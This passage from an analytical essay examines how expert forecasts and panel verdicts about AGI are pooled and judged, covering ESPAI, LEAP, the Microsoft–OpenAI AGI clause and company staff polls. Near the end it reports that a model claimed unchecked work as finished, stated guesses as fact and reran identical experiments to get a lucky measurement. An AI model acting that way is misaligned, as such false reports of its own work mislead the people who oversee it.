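Adamczewski could not apply the odds method to ESPAI because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer can't tell the difference. The method multiplies the forecasts' odds together, and a forecast of 0% has odds of zero, so a single 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, even with a thousand respondents. A single 100% makes it 100%, and if the answers include both, the formula has no result.

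Analysts can avoid the problem by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the choice of replacement then largely determines the result. If 70 experts say 50% and 30 say 0%, the odds method gives 34% when every 0% is changed to 10%, 20% when it is changed to 1%, and 11% when it is changed to 0.1%, although the experts' opinions are the same in each case. The mean of the original answers is 35%. For ESPAI, Adamczewski found that the mean of probabilities roughly matches the odds method with all answers limited to between 10% and 90%. He considers that limit severe because half the respondents had to say when the probability would reach exactly 10% and 90%.

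The answers about occupations for 2080 and 2100 also form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Reducing such answers to one date can easily produce a view that hardly anyone holds. Suppose 51 experts are confident that full automation will be feasible around 2040, and 49 are equally confident that it will take until about 2160. The median is 2040, but if two experts move from the first group to the second, it becomes 2160. The mean, about 2100, would be more stable, but all 100 experts would reject it. The organisers should report the size and date of each group and try to find out what the groups disagree about.

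However, the two clusters in ESPAI may partly reflect the format of the questions rather than two schools of thought. Respondents who gave probabilities forecast much later dates than those who gave years, and Adamczewski's curves combine the two formats. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here rather than divided. Plotting the two formats separately would help to settle the matter, since two peaks in each plot would mean that the researchers really are divided.

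### Majority verdicts

Some panels vote yes or no instead of giving probabilities. Suppose 11 experts vote on whether the flour vat has crossed its threshold. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has a probability of

C(11,6) × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵ + C(11,7) × 0.6⁷ × 0.4⁴ + … + 0.6¹¹ ≈ 0.75.

With 101 such experts, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for independent voters who all have the same chance of being right, above one half. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. The effect reverses when experts are right less than half the time. If each of the 11 experts were right 40% of the time,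 the majority would be right only 25% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse.

The theorem needs a correct answer for the voters to find, so it doesn't apply to a vote on whether an undefined "AGI" exists.

Independence is a demanding condition too. A secret ballot stops experts from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent, because they may all have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same mistaken concepts. Suppose that every expert relies on one test report about the vat. Reports like this point the right way 75% of the time, and then each expert has a 70% chance of being right. The other 25% of the time they are misleading, and each expert has only a 30% chance. Each expert is still right 60% of the time overall, but a large majority does much worse than Condorcet's theorem would suggest:

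| Number of experts | Majority right if experts are independent | Majority right if they share the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 75% |

When experts rely on the same report, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to follow it, so the majority can't be right more often than the report is.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that Condorcet's two conditions almost never both hold. If we consider only cases with the same misleading report, the experts' errors may well be independent, but most of the experts will be wrong. If we consider good and bad reports together, the typical expert is right more often than wrong, but the errors are no longer independent. They therefore give up the claim that huge groups are infallible but keep the more modest one that larger groups are more reliable, which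 still follows if experts face helpful evidence more often than equally misleading evidence. In the table, 101 experts do a little better than 11, which fits this claim.

A prominent colleague can mislead a panel as much as a bad report can. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite work by Boland on groups in which each voter has some probability of simply following an opinion leader. A very large group remains reliable only if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each voter's chance of being right alone. If p is 60%, the limit is one in six. Above that limit, the majority of a huge panel will be wrong whenever the leader is, so the panel will be right only 60% of the time, the same as a single expert.

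### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

Shared errors reduce the value of numerical forecasts as well. Suppose n experts each estimate the year in which vat flour will become cheap. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

If the errors were independent, the average of m experts would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that would be just as informative:

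m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of r = 0.3, the experts are equivalent to m = 100 ÷ 30.7 ≈ 3.3 independent experts. Recruiting 900 more would make almost no difference, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3. Even a very small correlation matters in a large survey. If the errors of ESPAI's 2,778 respondents had a correlation of only 0.01, the respondents would be equivalent to about 97 independent researchers.

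*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) called such limits "remarkably low". Correlated errors are also common in practice. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined all the panels in a database at Delft University of Technology, where Cooke developed his method. In the panels with correlations between experts, models that allowed for them forecast better than models that didn't. Wilson could measure these correlations because the questions had known answers. Nobody can do the same for forecasts of AGI until its arrival date is known, so an analyst has to guess r and should try several values. The formula is most useful as a warning that a large number of respondents may add little information. It also suggests recruiting experts who rely on different evidence, since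 ten economists who use different data could easily add more to a panel than a thousand more machine-learning researchers who read the same papers.

The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide to votes. In the example of the shared report, the correlation between any two experts being right is about 0.125. By the formula, 1,001 such experts are worth about 8 independent ones, whose majority would be right a little over 70% of the time, close to the true figure of 75%. Suppose instead that each expert is right 77% of the time in half of all cases and 43% of the time in the other half. The average is still 60% and the correlation is still about 0.12, so the formula again gives about 8. But a majority of 1,001 would be right only half the time, because it would almost always be wrong in the harder cases. To judge a vote, we need to know how often the shared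 evidence misleads most of the experts, which we can't work out from the correlation alone.

### What to report

Organisers should first report the spread of opinion, which a confidence interval around the pooled forecast doesn't show. The 95% band on ESPAI's published curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. Grace and colleagues point out that the band narrowed in 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. The range of the middle half of the answers is more informative. On LEAP's question about hard programming problems, the experts' median forecast for 2030 was 33%, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the top quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more.

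The organisers should choose the method for combining the answers, including any curve-fitting, the pooling rule and the weights, before they see the answers. Otherwise they can pick whichever method gives the result they prefer. They should also publish the result under at least one other reasonable method. If a panel votes, the organisers should report the count and how many members examined evidence of their own. "Eight of eleven experts said yes, and seven of the eight relied on the same test report" is much more useful than "a large majority said yes".

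Adamczewski advises against reducing ESPAI to a single year, and would give the 20% and 80% years instead. A short and honest account of the 2023 results might read:

In October 2023, AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do all human tasks or all human jobs better and more cheaply than people. Combining the two questions gives a median forecast of a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Averaging their probabilities for each question separately gives a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for jobs.

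## Questions settled by a future majority of experts

An expert panel can vote on whether a technology has already reached a threshold. Forecasters also predict how a panel will vote in five or fifty years. These forecasts are metapredictions. One example is a food chemist's forecast of a 60% chance that, by 2040, most food scientists would say vat flour was cheap.

### Why ask what a panel will say

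Suppose she had instead given a 60% chance that vat flour would be "transformative" by 2040. She and her critics could still disagree in 2040 about whether it was, and nobody could score her forecast. If the forecast is about a poll of food scientists, the organisers can settle it by holding the poll and counting the answers. Her Brier score is 0.16 if most of them say yes and 0.36 if they don't. Organisers can therefore check forecasts about a vague threshold and pay people for accurate ones.

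LEAP includes some questions that will be resolved and some that won't. Murphy and colleagues decided not to resolve the question about the Technological Richter Scale because it is "inherently subjective", and instead offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations. For a question about three scenarios of AI progress, they promised to poll the panel in December 2030. The organisers acknowledge that if accuracy prizes give large sums to only the top few forecasters, an extreme answer may have a better chance of winning than an honest one.

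Organisers can also appoint a small group to decide the answer. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of draft forecasting questions on the EA Forum, asks whether AI will generate most of the design work behind at least 15% of American patents, and leaves the answer to a "resolution council". Such a council can study the evidence more closely than a panel of several hundred can, but its decision depends more on who its members are. Metaprediction is also possible for questions that evidence may never settle. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)* asked AI researchers and members of the public to forecast what the research community would think in 2034 about whether AI systems have experiences.

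Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to collect a prize, so Murphy and colleagues are considering methods that compare people's answers with one another now. In one method, reciprocal scoring, each forecaster tries to predict the forecast of another skilled group. If she expects that group to be accurate, her best guess at its answer is also her best guess at the truth. But if she thinks the group is biased, she earns more by predicting its biased answer.

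### Will most of the panel agree that AGI exists?

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists under LEAP's detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. If the panel does reach such agreement, the median year is 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

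These dates assume that agreement eventually comes, so they are earlier than the expert's overall forecast. Suppose an expert gave the median answer to every question. She would see an 80% chance that agreement ever comes and, if it does, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Her overall chance of agreement is then 20% by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If she spreads her probability evenly between 2050 and 2065, her overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore gives a date several years too early for her, and also treats the panel's agreement as if it were AGI itself.

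The Forecasting Research Institute gives no newer figure in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the May and June survey, or in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the June and July survey. The panel might well choose an earlier date now. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected less progress than occurred.

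In autumn 2023 the Imagining the Digital Future centre at Elon University asked how likely it was that there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 experts and analysts who answered its questions on AGI, 45% called this somewhat or very likely, 49% called it somewhat or very unlikely, and 6% didn't know. The 45% is a share of people, not a probability, and could include some who put the chance at 55% and others who put it at 95%.

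LEAP's median answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, and someone who believed that would presumably have answered "unlikely" in Elon's survey. So nearly half of Elon's respondents seem to have been more optimistic than LEAP's typical expert, even though they answered two and a half years earlier and were asked about a consensus, which normally takes more than a bare majority. This is probably partly because Elon described AGI as AI that can apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks, which is much easier to achieve than LEAP's standard of beating very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The two groups may also have held different views of AI. Elon's researchers didn't specify which scientists count or how many have to agree, so nobody will be able to score the answers in 2040.

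LEAP's question specifies how many experts must agree, but someone still has to hold the vote after the panel's three years are over. The organisers promised to recruit a replacement panel for their 2030 poll if necessary, with 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% industry staff and 10% economists. The question described the existing panel as having this mix, but by the time of the report 22% of the experts were computer scientists and 20% were economists. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the groups' forecasts, so the mix may not matter much in 2030. A vote in 2050 is harder to predict because many of the voters won't be members of today's panel and may have different ideas about what counts as outperforming a professional.

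### When the panel could be wrong

A panel can say yes because the threshold has been crossed or because its members are mistaken. A forecaster has to add the two chances together:

P(panel says yes) = P(true) × P(yes if true) + P(false) × P(yes if false)

The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives an example on the EA Forum. A forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance that AI progress will be rapid by 2030. If it is, she gives a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer. If it isn't, she still gives a 20% chance that the panel will say so. Her forecast of the panel's verdict should therefore be

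0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%.

This is much higher than her own 23%, mainly because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid, and whenever it isn't, the panel could mistakenly say yes. Even if she thought the panel had only a 10% chance of error in either direction, her forecast would be 28%. Her forecast can match her belief if the two kinds of error happen to cancel out, so titotal isn't quite right that they match only if she thinks the panel is certain to be right. For example, if the chance of a mistaken yes were 3% rather than 20%, her forecast would also be 23%.

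The same formula applies to the food chemist's answers. She gave cheap vat flour a 20% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045, so she presumably gives it about 35% by 2040. If she is 95% sure that her colleagues would recognise success, her 60% forecast implies that she sees about a 41% chance that they would announce success if it had not happened.

Readers can work backwards from a metaprediction only if they know how reliable the forecaster thinks the panel is:

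P(true) = (P(panel says yes) − P(yes if false)) ÷ (P(yes if true) − P(yes if false))

Someone who agrees with LEAP's 80% forecast for AGI, and thinks that the panel would recognise AGI 95% of the time and has a 10% chance of announcing it wrongly, must believe that AGI has an 82% chance of arriving before 2100. If she puts the chance of a wrong announcement at 40%, the same forecast implies that she gives AGI only a 73% chance. A 40% chance of error isn't absurd, because the question covers more than seventy years and a single mistaken majority would be enough to settle it wrongly. Someone who thinks the panel's verdict is no better than a coin toss will forecast 50% whatever she believes about AI.

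### What the 23% meant

The 23% in titotal's example comes from LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025. Panellists read three descriptions of what AI might do by the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI is a capable assistant. Under "moderate progress", it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person up to five days, and draft novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing. Under "rapid progress", it can write prize-worthy novels, outperform every freelance programmer and compress years of research into weeks or months. The panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match for reality. The experts' average predictions were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

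In their report of 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world that most closely matched rapid progress. A footnote instead described the answers as the probability that panellists would choose that scenario. Neither description matched the question the organisers had asked. Yarrow Bouchard, who wrote *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, spotted the problem, and titotal pursued it with the organisers. By 2 December they had corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

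A candidate's predicted share of the vote is different from her chance of winning. As Bouchard points out, an election model that predicts 55% of the vote for a candidate may give her a 90% chance of victory. The same distinction applies to the 23%. One panellist might be sure that close to 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid", which rules out a majority. Another might see a 45% chance that 51% of them will choose it and a 55% chance that nobody will. Her average is also about 23%, but she thinks a majority is nearly as likely as not.

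The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. In titotal's example, the panel has 57 members. If progress is rapid, 49 of them will say so, and if it isn't, 13 will say so anyway. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance can expect these errors:

| Her answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 people (23% of the panel) | 298 | 8.3 |
| 21.3 people (37% of the panel) | 230 | 12.8 |

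Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, so her best forecast is the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21.3. Under absolute error, her best forecast is the median outcome, which is 13 because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid. (The post gives 20 and 11 people, which don't follow from its inputs.) LEAP uses squared error for this kind of question, so the correct answer is 21.3 out of 57, or 37%. With absolute error it would be 13 out of 57, or 23%, which matches her probability of rapid progress only by coincidence.

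Few panellists can have done this calculation. The question ran to more than three pages, most of them about the scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what people were supposed to predict. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. If most people gave their own probability of rapid progress, the report's original sentence described their beliefs better than the corrected one does. The correction makes the report consistent with the questionnaire, but it isn't evidence of what the respondents had in mind.

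The organisers defended the question by saying that they wanted to be able to score it, and that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that he trusts the panel more than any one member. Even if a panellist will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is still useful to hear what that panellist expects the others to say. Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

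titotal accepts the last point, and it seems right. The report's claim that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies also rests on forecasts about white-collar jobs and mathematics. The need for scoring is a good reason to ask about the panel, but not a reason to leave out the simpler question. And a single number can't separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of his colleagues. The post recommends asking each panellist for the probability of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would agree with her if a given scenario came true. The organisers could score the last two, and the first would tell readers what they most want to know.

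In a later survey, conducted in May and June 2026, LEAP's experts estimated the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Combining these into one overall estimate requires the probability of each scenario, which the first survey's question doesn't provide.

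### How slow is "slow progress"?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios. Even in the "slow progress" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard considered this close to AGI, and put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. Because the questionnaire offered no slower scenario, panellists may have been led to treat these capabilities as the minimum to expect. Bouchard would have made the slowest scenario one in which AI more or less stagnates.

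One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario describes would still count as slow. The author added that LEAP has other questions for extreme outcomes, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Under the "best match" rule, every future fits one of the scenarios, but people who understand the rule can still be anchored. Bouchard's evidence that the scenario is extravagant is mixed. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, but a slow robot that needs help wouldn't meet their question's conditions. For software, the underestimates Todd describes suggest that the scenario was less of a leap than Bouchard thought.

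The author's last reply points to a problem with the question. If people who read the same page in 2025 couldn't agree whether it described the present, they will probably disagree in December 2030 about which page describes the world then. The poll's exact percentage will therefore partly measure how people read the descriptions. A commenter on Bouchard's post suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately what AI can already do. The organisers could give that version to a random half of the panel and see whether the forecasts differ.

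### Rewarding people for knowing what others think

Asking experts about their colleagues can also help organisers learn what those experts believe themselves. An engineer may not want to admit that she thinks her company's product has failed, and organisers can't reward her for accuracy if nobody can check the answer. In 2004 the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum as a solution. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the whole group will answer. She earns points both for predicting close to the real split and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

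Suppose 100 food scientists vote on whether the flour vat has crossed its threshold. A new cost report shows that it has, but only 40 of them have read it. Those 40 vote yes and predict that 35% of the group will vote yes. The other 60 vote no and predict that 15% will vote yes. The average prediction is 23% (0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 15%), but 40% actually vote yes.

The points for a person's own answer are

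ln(actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares).

The geometric means of the predicted shares are about 21% for "yes" and 76% for "no", so a yes answer scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.21) ≈ 0.64 and a no answer scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.76) ≈ −0.24. The penalty for an inaccurate prediction is the sum, over both answers, of the actual share × ln(actual share ÷ predicted share). It is about 0.01 for the yes voters and 0.18 for the no voters. After subtracting it, the yes voters, who read the report, score about 0.64 and the no voters about −0.42.

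The method encourages honesty because people's own opinions affect their estimates of what others think. Someone who believes the vat has succeeded should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, so she should also expect "yes" to score highest. Prelec proved that honesty gives the highest expected score if everyone else is honest too, the group is large and its members start from shared assumptions.

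Researchers can also use the same data to choose an answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. In the example, "yes" gets 40% against a predicted 23%, so the rule picks it even though most of the scientists voted no. In tests that included American state capitals, the prices of artworks and diagnoses of skin lesions, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

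The rule works when a well-informed minority knows that it is a minority. If the 40 scientists had read a press release with false cost figures, they would have voted and predicted the same way, and the rule would have chosen the wrong answer. Like Condorcet's theorem, the rule also needs a question with a correct answer.

Experts are sometimes very poor judges of their colleagues' opinions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey. In May and June 2022, the survey asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, for their own views and for predictions of how others would answer. Only 17% agreed that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, given the computing power and data that might exist this century. On average,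 respondents had predicted that 47% would agree. They also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks and underestimated how many thought that insights from linguistics and other sciences were important. Enthusiasts for scale may have been more visible than doubters.

The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so its results are weak evidence of what these researchers believe now. But the respondents misjudged their own field's opinions at the time by 30 percentage points, even though they didn't have to forecast anything. A LEAP panellist who predicts the result of a vote in 2050 can make the same mistake, and also has to guess how AI will develop and who will be on the panel. The organisers could measure part of this error today by asking the panellists to predict how many of them would currently say that AGI exists, holding the vote the same week, and publishing the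 gap beside the forecast for 2050.

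## Declarations by companies, panels and editors

Most announcements that a technology has crossed a threshold come without a written definition, a list of voters or a count, all of which LEAP's panel will have when it votes on AGI. The announcement may be a chief executive's post, a research firm's verdict or an editor's headline. Readers then have to find out who decided, by what definition, on what evidence, and what they stood to gain.

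### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, the commercial relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI depended partly on whether AGI existed. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI made it the preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from that point. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, but the only public definition was the line in OpenAI's charter about "most economically valuable work". According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026), news reports at the time said that OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by applying a vague definition to its own product.

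Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and this time the contract set a financial threshold for AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft's money, but it's a poor measure of what a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a chatbot that can't do most jobs, or build a system that does every job and lose money because competitors sell the same thing for less. The threshold was also open to dispute, since a system can have the ability to earn $100 billion long before it does so. Kahn notes that OpenAI reportedly took in $13 billion in 2025 and still burned $8 billion in cash.

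People at both companies used the term AGI in public without regard to the contract. In March 2023 Microsoft researchers published a paper that described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI, although actual AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights under the contract. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it".

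On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision.

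The new arrangement was an improvement because OpenAI no longer made the final decision on its own claim, which protected Microsoft against a false declaration. But the panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it, nothing in the published terms would have let the panel or anyone else establish that AGI had arrived.

Neither company published the names of the panel's members, how many there would be, who would choose them or what would make them independent. They also did not publish the definition, the evidence the members would see, the size of majority they needed, or whether they would have to explain their verdict. The panel needed accountants if the definition was still the one about profits, but people who study work and wages if it was the charter's. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, the companies said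 that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but they did not say what the definition was.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI would now pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that this ended the AGI clause. The panel had been in the contract for six months, and OpenAI had never given it a declaration to verify. A date and a cap are much easier to plan around than a panel's opinion, which is probably why both companies accepted them. The new terms also made it less risky for OpenAI to use the word "AGI". If Brockman had announced an "AGI era" in March, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask whether he had just made a declaration under the contract, but by September no payment depended on such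 a declaration.

### When a company polls its own staff

Anthropic regularly has to judge whether one of its models could replace its researchers, because such a model might speed up AI development dangerously. Automatically scored tests used to help, but recent models do too well on almost all of them. The company has also surveyed its staff. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes a survey of how employees use the model. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a staff poll had become the main evidence.

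METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of that poll. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Of the sixteen participants, eleven chose the lowest available answer. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

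The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen employees had put the chance that the model could replace a junior colleague by May at 40%, the result would have been the same as if they had all put it at zero. This is a serious flaw in a poll meant to rule out a danger. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people type any percentage. It also objected to a table heading about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which could nudge people towards lower answers.

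The follow-up conversations introduced a subtler bias. If three of the sixteen misread the question and answered too high, and two others misread it and answered too low, an organiser who calls back only the people with high answers will correct just the first three mistakes. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but employees might still feel more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, also worried about groupthink and professional pressure.

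METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but on the strength of other evidence, including its own tests. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. (Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, and METR says that it would like future reviews to go ahead without such a right.)

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations with the respondents would lower these numbers, as they had the time before, but it didn't hold any this time. This avoided the bias of the earlier follow-up but left a result that Anthropic itself didn't fully trust.

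Eighteen people is also a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from the research staff, one "yes" out of 18 is compatible with anything from almost nobody to 27% of the staff holding that view. Anthropic could have asked more people, since it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for a separate study of how its staff use Claude. If the same share of a group that size had said yes, the upper limit would have been about 11%.

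The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the poll, made the final judgement that the model was not close to replacing researchers, relying on conversations with employees and on watching their work. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgement was hard to show to outsiders, so it published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments on a finished task, mostly rerunning identical code to get a better measurement by chance.

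Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the average answer was about fourfold. gentic.news reports a similar median from a March poll of 130 research staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it isn't clear what a fourfold gain means. Taken literally, it means the company should be indifferent between having the model and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now.

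Anthropic concluded that a fourfold gain fell well short of its other threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It reasoned that researchers also need computing power, so progress rises much more slowly than their output, and estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly a fortyfold productivity gain. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, that estimate implies a power of about 0.19 (40^0.19 ≈ 2), and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30% (4^0.19 ≈ 1.3). With a power of 0.5, the same poll result would have put the model exactly on the threshold. The conclusion therefore depended more on the company's estimate of how productivity affects progress, which staff weren't asked about, than on their answers.

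The method changed again in June, when Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 contained no poll results on whether the model could replace a researcher. The threshold is also much higher than in the earlier polls. It requires models that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or automation that dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic relied on its staff's daily experience with the model, the trend in the model's test scores, internal measures of research speed and an outside assessment by METR. It also examined 886 everyday uses of the model. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't.

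These examples are better evidence than the polls because an outsider can read them and disagree. But they lack a comparison, since nobody counted how often the company's human engineers claim to have tested something they haven't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists no staff poll either, and rates the model "well below" the company's researchers and engineers.

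Anthropic has conflicting interests in judging whether a model has crossed the threshold. Finding that it has would bring the company extra work and scrutiny, but a reputation for powerful models brings customers. The first interest matters most in a safety document, so a "no" from the company deserves more checking than a "yes" would.

### The verdicts of 2026

The incentives are simpler for a company that sells chips. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang when AI would be able to start and grow a technology business worth $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. Kahn reports that he then hedged, because Fridman had not said that the company needed to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman's definition of AGI was explicit, but few AI researchers would accept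 it.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, who had called the site "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang also mentioned the next 400,000 chips in his post. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in its headline that the market didn't care, though investors might have been expected to care more than anyone. They may not have believed Huang, or they may have thought the label added nothing to what they already knew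 about Astra.

Brockman was more careful than the headlines suggested. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the crucial model might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor, and that "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". This is mostly a prediction about what other people will judge to be AGI, so he could be right even if their thresholds had nothing in common. He also said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

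The research and advisory firm Forrester did what neither executive had done and used criteria it had written down beforehand. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and had predicted that a first, "competent" stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* scores Astra against that first stage:

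- **Tool-building.** Astra passed, because it wrote its own software libraries in the middle of playing unfamiliar games.
- **Self-learning.** Astra barely passed. What it learned disappeared at the end of the session, and it needed OpenAI's special setup to remember things even that long.
- **Collaboration.** Forrester calls this "the thin leg". Current models can clarify a goal by asking questions, but unreliably.

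Forrester published the criteria a year early, which is a strength because it could not fit them to Astra. But by its own summary, Astra barely meets two of the three criteria, and Forrester declared AGI anyway. The first stage also only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd description of general intelligence. Forrester sells advice to companies planning for AI, and the announcement ends by inviting clients to book a session.

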